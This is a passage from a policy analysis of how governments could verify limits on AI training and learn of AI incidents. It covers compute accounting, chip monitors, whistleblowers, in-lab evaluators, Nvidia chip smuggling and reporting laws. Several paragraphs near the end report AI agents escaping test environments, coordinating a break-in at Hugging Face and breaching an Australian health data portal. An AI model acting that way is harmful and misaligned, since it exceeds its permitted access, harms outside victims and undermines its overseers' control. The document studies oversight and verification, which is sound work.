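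Suppose a site has 20,000 H100s, which can supply 1.8 million chip-days over 90 days, and inspectors can confirm how the host used 1.7 million of those chip-days. The remaining 100,000 would be enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3.5% of the threshold. Inspectors could therefore rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ operations at that site, even without knowing how the host used that time.

But the saved copies contain the trained model, which may be worth billions of dollars and have military uses, so neither government would hand them to the other. The work would have to take place on computers that both had inspected and neither could secretly alter, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". AI calculations can also give slightly different results when repeated, so inspectors need a way to tell ordinary variation from a false record.

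Chips could also record their own work. Many already have security features that check their software when they start up or protect data while they process it. According to Baker and colleagues, such features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. They are also the hardest for both countries to trust. China would have to believe that a chip designed in California was not being used to spy on it, and the United States would have to believe that Chinese engineers had not altered the chip after delivery. Countries might have to replace chips that were not secure enough.

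Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues still thought two rivals would find it difficult to trust any single component, and they designed their recorder so that neither side would have to.

### Asking the people involved

A hidden training run needs engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom might talk. If 200 people know about it and each has an independent 1% chance of telling inspectors, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. If each person's chance is only 0.1%, that falls to about 18%. The 1% and 0.1% figures are invented, and nobody knows the real one, which is why Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear.

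A state can also choose loyal staff and punish those who talk. Vladimir Pasechnik defected from the Soviet biological weapons programme about 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the ban on them. An agreement could offer whistleblowers safe passage abroad, and inspectors could interview staff separately and compare their answers. Even so, Chinese engineers would probably not speak as freely as American ones.

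Still, of the sources in the table, only people are likely to reveal why a run took place. A power meter, for example, cannot show that a model declared as commercial was really for the air force.

### How soon an agreement could rely on these checks

Two studies, one by Scher and Thiergart and the other by Baker and colleagues, concluded that governments could eventually verify limits on AI training, but that most of the technical methods still needed years of work. Both studies rest on favourable assumptions. Scher and Thiergart assumed that national leaders were strongly committed to an agreement, although they also assumed that a well-funded state would try to evade it. Baker and colleagues considered only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

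They differ over what could support an agreement until the technology is ready. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors in data centres do by hand what devices might do later. The methods closest to ready in Baker and colleagues' scheme are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. For an agreement with China, inspectors seem the sounder choice, because their findings would not depend on Chinese citizens informing on their own government.

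Researchers also differ on power readings. Scher and Thiergart expected training to be difficult to identify from power use if a state was trying to hide it, unless inspectors could also see the code for a time. Baker and colleagues included power meters and similar sensors in one of six "layers" of checks, each of which might verify compliance by itself once fully developed. The 2026 tests lend some support to the second view, but they come from single chips and simulations. They are also not fully independent of it, since Baker helped write the data-centre study and Kulp, Baker's co-author on the 2025 report, helped write one of the single-chip studies.

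Governments could start testing verification methods before they agree on any limit. Daley points to a group of scientists who spent two decades developing ways to detect nuclear tests. Negotiators later built those methods into the 1996 test ban treaty. AI is moving much too fast for that timetable, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially or in each country separately. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended in August 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

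### More checking can make agreement harder

Daley's main objection is that these problems make one another worse. A host government that fears spying will limit what inspectors can see. The other government then has more doubts and asks for more access, which makes the host more fearful. Domestic opponents on either side can use any remaining doubt to argue that the whole agreement is unverifiable.

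Better technology does not necessarily help, because software that can detect a secret training run from power readings might also work out how often a laboratory runs experiments. The inspecting government can also store the readings and analyse them again years later with better AI, so the host has to consider what its rival might learn in 2030 as well as today.

The most practical response is to design checks that give inspectors an answer and little else. Cankaya and colleagues attempt this with their recorder, and the host could monitor the outgoing cable to confirm that only the codes reached the inspectors. Daley expects such designs to slow the cycle but not end it, because no one has shown that they would withstand a hostile state.

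It also helps that this agreement requires only warning. Under a cap on training, a missed run could leave the other side permanently behind, so governments would want near certainty that none had been missed. If both sides may train whatever they like as long as they declare it, a missed run does less harm, and a government might accept somewhat weaker checks to keep more of its secrets.

### Compute is becoming a worse measure of capability

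If all the checks worked, inspectors would know how much computing each side had done, but they would know less each year about what its models could do.

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. The table shows how this would shorten the time a hidden site needs if its H100s stay the same.

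| | Operations for the same capability | Time with 10,000 chips | Time with 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 9½ months | 8 years |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 7 weeks | 16 months |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 8 days | 11½ weeks |

A site with 1,000 chips is too small for satellites to pick out reliably. Today it would be almost useless for a secret run of this kind, but in two years it could finish one in under three months. The 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations that inspectors could not explain in the accounting example would also be enough by then. The sixfold figure is an estimate, and progress may slow. If efficiency only tripled each year, the same model would need only 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years.

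A fixed threshold would also allow increasingly powerful models. After two years of sixfold annual gains in training efficiency, a run just below 10²⁶ operations would achieve what takes about 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations today.

Under a declaration threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the United States would not have had to declare some of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, even though they advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer operations than this. Many had used far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, which is a concern for anyone trying to judge a rival's training from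 outside.

Capability also depends increasingly on what happens after the initial training on large amounts of text. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems. Much of the computing in that stage goes into producing answers, so power-meter readings may look more like those from ordinary use than from training. Models also do better when they can compute for longer on each task. The UK's AI Security Institute set a hacking exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says no model could complete it unless allowed at least 30 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

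Lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient would keep the limit meaningful, but the agreement would then cover many more companies and much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the threshold falls, the ability to find hidden data centres would be the first part of the system to fail. The agreement would therefore probably last only a limited time, perhaps a few years. Daley holds a similar view, that compute is defensible for now but not permanently.

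In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a different yardstick, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training, and a lower score is better. Kaplan objected that it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored better than its o3 model on a closely related measure, so a limit based on perplexity would have restricted GPT-4.5 first, even though o3 was clearly more capable on Anthropic's index of benchmark results.

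A rival could not easily check perplexity or a benchmark score, because its inspectors would need access to the model and would have to be sure that the host had shown them its best one. Compute is a poorer guide to capability, but inspectors can count chips without seeing the model. An agreement might use compute to decide which projects must be declared and leave each government to run its own tests of what the models can do.

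### Detection might come too late

If the other government discovers a breach only after training has finished, the violator could already have copied the model to a military network. Late discovery of this kind is the most likely way for the agreement to fail Nitze's standard, which requires detecting a violation in time to respond.

Speed therefore matters as much as accuracy. A run of 10²⁶ operations on 30,000 H100s takes about three months, which leaves time to notice and object. After two years of sixfold annual gains, the equivalent run would take less than three days. Monthly inspections and re-run samples would be far too slow. Power meters might be fast enough, since the single-chip monitor responded in seconds and the data-centre method caught most simulated runs within hours. But somebody would still have to confirm that the alarm was real and get both governments to act. Daley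 recommends agreeing in advance on a fast procedure for challenges and on graduated penalties, such as tighter inspection or loss of market access.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outsiders who work inside an AI company might learn about a training run while the company is still planning it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that every leading developer give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called this arrangement the key step towards making any commitment to slow down verifiable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed in November that the law require such evaluators, along with risk assessments, outside testing, and limits on using AI to build more powerful AI.

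American companies have begun to let outside evaluators in voluntarily. In September 2026, six of them signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, office space, company computers and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customers' data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

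These evaluators could see things that a power meter would not show. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company considers some information, such as compute and training details, too commercially sensitive to publish, and instead gives evaluators deep access to its information. An evaluator in METR's position might therefore notice that a run was larger than declared, or that reinforcement learning had made the model from a small run unexpectedly powerful.

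METR's first results show both the value and the limits of this access. METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, notes that Anthropic redacted some of the evidence that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see, much as the public does with the State Department's classified annexes.

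The companies also choose their own evaluators, which raises doubts about independence. In a later post, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argued that the laboratories had not provided the full employee-like access they promised, because they had intellectual property to protect. If American companies hesitate to show their secrets to an American nonprofit, they are even less likely to show them to Chinese officials.

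In an agreement with China, evaluators would be most useful for checking what companies tell their own government. American evaluators would make the American declaration more accurate, and Chinese evaluators could do the same for China's. But neither government would have much reason to believe the other's evaluators. METR reports to the public and could contradict Anthropic, whereas a Chinese evaluator who contradicted the state might face prison. Evaluators at commercial laboratories also wouldn't learn of a secret military project elsewhere. The two governments would still need chip records, satellites and inspectors to look for one.

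## Restrictions on AI cooperation and the word of developers

Any report a government sends a rival about its AI industry depends on what companies have told it. American limits on AI dealings with China already rely on companies' word. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion* noted in 2025 that people in China could legally receive Nvidia chips that American law forbade anyone to send there. Because these limits are national laws under which China has promised nothing, smuggling is not evidence that Beijing has broken a pledge. Smuggling cases are still useful evidence about self-reporting, because prosecutors, customs officers and journalists have been able to compare what companies said with where the chips went.

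### What the rules restrict and who reports

The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, signed on 18 December 2025, gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove AI made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, or by the investment firm High Flyer and companies tied to it. Section 1532, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, also bars contractors from using this AI on Pentagon work. For other Chinese AI companies, the Secretary of Defense only has to consider a ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) overstates the section's scope by describing it as a general prohibition on AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

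The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, testing, military operations such as counter-terrorism, and "mission critical functions". The testing waiver is useful for monitoring, since examining a published Chinese model is one way to learn, without China's help, what it can do. But Section 1532 does not require the Secretary to tell Congress how many waivers there are or whether the removal is complete. In this respect it is weaker than the old rule on military contacts, which required the Secretary to sign a certificate. Contractors' compliance is also hard to check from outside, because an engineer can download a DeepSeek model and run it on an office computer without sending anything to China.

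The outbound investment rules prohibit Americans from funding some deals in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology, and require them to notify the Treasury Department of others. Investors have to work out for themselves which rules apply to a deal. According to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026), the defence act added supercomputing and hypersonic systems, and extended the rules to five more countries, including Russia and Iran. The government has until mid-March 2027 to put the changes into effect. The Treasury may, but need not, publish a list of foreign companies that do restricted work. Outsiders could use such a list to spot announced deals that an investor might have failed to report.

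Chip exports matter most for AI training. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy with an American licence, The Straits Times reported. Until recently, however, Chinese companies could often legally rent better chips in other countries. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

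A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts these rentals. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. That many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule covers far smaller customers than a declared limit on large training runs would.

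The rule relies on companies to check one another. Suppliers must keep records of how a data centre screens its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Without that presumption, a supplier could reduce its legal risk by not asking for the information.

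The Commerce Department also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the department receives a monthly report listing the product, quantity, parties and destination of each transaction, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

| Restriction | Who reports | To whom | Who checks |
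|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon ban on DeepSeek and High Flyer AI | Section 1532 requires no report | | The Pentagon itself |
| Outbound investment | Investors | Treasury Department | Treasury Department |
| Chip exports and overseas data centres | Exporters, and American-headquartered buyers in five countries | Commerce Department | Suppliers and data centres check their customers; Commerce agents inspect some sites |

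### Nvidia's statements about smuggling

Nvidia's public statements can be tested against later evidence. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of its restricted chips had reached China in three months. Nvidia told the newspaper there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". That November its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg the company had found "no diversion" to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

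On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee under oath, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* reports that he first suspected this "around 2025". But he maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never knowingly diverted chips, and said it had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had been a major customer.

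Nvidia may well have complied, but its compliance covers only its own conduct. Huang said the chips went astray "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia could therefore truthfully say it broke no rule even if large numbers of chips reached China. Its claim of "no evidence" is also weak because it had limited means of tracking its products after a sale.

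The timing of the November 2025 statement is harder to explain. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, federal investigators asked for Nvidia's records on Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June. Huang testified that Nvidia's general counsel made that decision after running into obstacles to inspecting some shipments. Five months later, Huang told the public there was no diversion.

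Huang said he learned of the sales ban "sometime later" but could not recall when. If he did not know in November, the company's most prominent statement on smuggling left out something its lawyers knew. He also acknowledged that he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about a personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive, so nobody reading his earlier assurances could have taken it into account.

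### What prosecutors and customs records added

By November 2026 the Justice Department had charged 17 defendants in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. In one case, four men allegedly used a fake property business in Tampa, Florida, to send hundreds of Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia (Bloomberg, *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China*, 2025). In a much larger case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips, according to Epoch AI.

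Court records also show why a seller's paperwork can appear legitimate. Fortune (2026) quotes messages in which an alleged smuggler told a partner to delete every reference to China because such references would attract the American government's attention. A supplier that received the edited version would have had nothing suspicious to report.

Customs data provided another way to check Megaspeed's chip inventory. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to press reports cited by C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade. Bloomberg compared the imports with what Nvidia had seen on visits to Megaspeed's data centres and found a gap of tens of thousands of chips, according to a summary in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. The chips Nvidia counted may all have been where Megaspeed said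 they were, but the visits alone would not have revealed the gap.

The gap does not prove that the chips went to China, since some could have been in storage or at other sites. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, a repost of a Reuters investigation, says that Megaspeed's internal documents do not show hardware reaching China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country, but its trade ministry said that it had "never cleared" the company and that its visits to data centres did not amount to clearance (CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*). Singaporean police are investigating whether servers were sent on from Malaysia, contrary to what companies had declared.

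A server rack found in Shanghai provides more direct evidence. It held 72 restricted Nvidia chips, and its Taiwanese maker, Gigabyte, used the serial numbers to trace it to a customer in Malaysia. Gigabyte said it had obtained the export permits and signed agreements barring resale to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Like the serial numbers on missiles under New START, the rack's serial numbers connected an object in the wrong place to a particular declared transaction, but only after somebody had found the rack. Malaysia's trade minister responded by urging Nvidia to disclose its list of Malaysian buyers, which the government evidently lacked.

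Public records also miss a great deal. In six months of Chinese government records, C4ADS found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, going to universities and research institutes. It traced another $13.4 million worth through trade data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Prosecutors allege smuggling worth billions of dollars, which an analyst relying only on open records could have dismissed as trivial. C4ADS warned that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

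The government was also slow to act on what it knew. The Commerce Department opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024 but did not blacklist the company until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of delaying despite repeated warnings. Better company reports would have had limited value if officials were reluctant to use them.

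### From developer to government to rival

If the United States reported AI incidents to China, a developer would first decide what to tell the US government, which would then decide what to tell China. The developer may leave things out to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits, and the government may do so to protect secrets or its diplomacy.

At present, little obliges American developers to tell the federal government about accidents. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes what it asks of each company:

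- controls that monitor what its models can do and prevent them from accidentally hacking other systems
- an internal team that tests those controls and sees that problems are fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reviewers' reports

Under this arrangement, the reports go no further than the company's own board. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and the heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies attended the meeting without signing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The accord mentions possible future laws, and Amodei called it only "a start".

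The federal government also has a voluntary process for reviewing the most advanced models, but in September its rules were still confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish them. If Washington told Beijing that a model had passed a review with secret criteria, Chinese officials would not know what standards the model had met.

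China gives its regulators more formal power. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China may have to file with the authorities and complete a security assessment before launch. Regulators can also inspect the training data and algorithms. China's newest safety framework lists dangers such as models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, but it is guidance and does not give outside evaluators the right to stay in a laboratory during training.

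These powers apply only when a company serves the public. Zhao pointed out that publishing a model's weights may not count as providing a service. Building a model only for the army presumably would not count either. Beijing can therefore learn a good deal about a Chinese chatbot, but the results go to the Chinese state, and an American reader would have to trust the state's account of them.

Recent incidents in which AI agents left their test environments offer a small test of voluntary disclosure. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that OpenAI published details of how its agents had coordinated when they broke into Hugging Face, which counts in the company's favour. But the public learned from The New York Times, not OpenAI, that executives had allegedly dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.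 And according to VOA, it was Australia's government that said an OpenAI agent had breached one of its health data portals.

Promptness is harder to judge because outsiders rarely know when a company's staff first noticed a problem. These incidents are also an unusually easy test of disclosure, because each had an outside victim who might have spoken up anyway. A company would not face that pressure to disclose if the agent had never left its network.

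A notification channel between governments would therefore need mandatory reporting at home first, as Triolo told VOA. In a hypothetical case, if developers notice 80% of serious incidents and report half of those, and their government passes on half of the reports, the rival learns of 20% of serious incidents. If the government passed on every report, the rival would still learn of only 40%. If the law also got developers to report 90% of the incidents they noticed, the rival would learn of 72%.

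### Checks on what developers say

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A false statement about catastrophic risk can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The reporting duty is narrow because a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so an agent that broke into another company's servers might not qualify. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that would codify recent and pending state laws (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

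Penalties for false statements do more to prevent lies than to produce full answers, because careful witnesses can avoid perjury by saying less. Huang's account under oath was franker than his remarks a year earlier, though much more evidence had come out by then. But Representative Brian Mast, who had questioned him in private two days before, said the phrases he heard most often were "I do not recall" and "I don't know", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

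Subpoenas avoid this problem because sales records and emails do not depend on anyone's memory. Investigators can also question people separately. Lawmakers said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contradicted Huang in testimony the day after Huang's private interview. But investigators need to know roughly what to ask for, and an American subpoena is of little use against a laboratory in Beijing.

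An audit's independence depends on its terms. In November 2026 Megaspeed said it had hired an American law firm to count its chips and assess its compliance, but it did not disclose how many chips it owned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The auditors would have to start from customs records and Nvidia's sales data to find any chips missing from Megaspeed's own inventory. An auditor of AI incidents would likewise need more than the company's incident reports.

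Whistleblowers can reveal what is missing from such files. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, but mainly those whose work involves managing safety risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who sees an agent behaving strangely may have less protection.

European Union law goes further than any of these checks by letting a regulator test models itself. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Because the Commission answers to neither Washington nor Beijing, each might trust its findings about the other's companies more than the other government's assurances. But the act excludes AI used only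 for military purposes, so these powers would not apply to the systems covered by the Shenzhen understanding.

### The companies' case for voluntary reporting

Companies can point out that voluntary arrangements have already produced some oversight. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites developers' earlier commitments to the White House and their partnerships with the government's AI testing centre. Companies can also act before officials do, as Nvidia did when it cut off Megaspeed. According to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*, Nvidia has since developed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect diverted chips, appointed a chief compliance officer and created a board committee on national security and export controls.

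This record is mixed because Nvidia acted early but privately. Its decision to stop selling to Megaspeed became widely known only in November 2026, when the government published its timeline. Most of the new safeguards also came after investigators and journalists had exposed the problem, which suggests that outside pressure was a major reason for them.

A better argument is that people admit more when they do not fear punishment. American pilots have sent confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA since 1976, in return for limited protection from penalties, and regulators have learned from these reports about hazards that no crash had yet revealed. An AI developer might likewise describe a near miss to a confidential body but hide it from a prosecutor. Aircraft operators must also report accidents, and government investigators can examine the wreckage. The law could similarly require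 AI developers to report break-ins and serious harm, while letting them report near misses confidentially.
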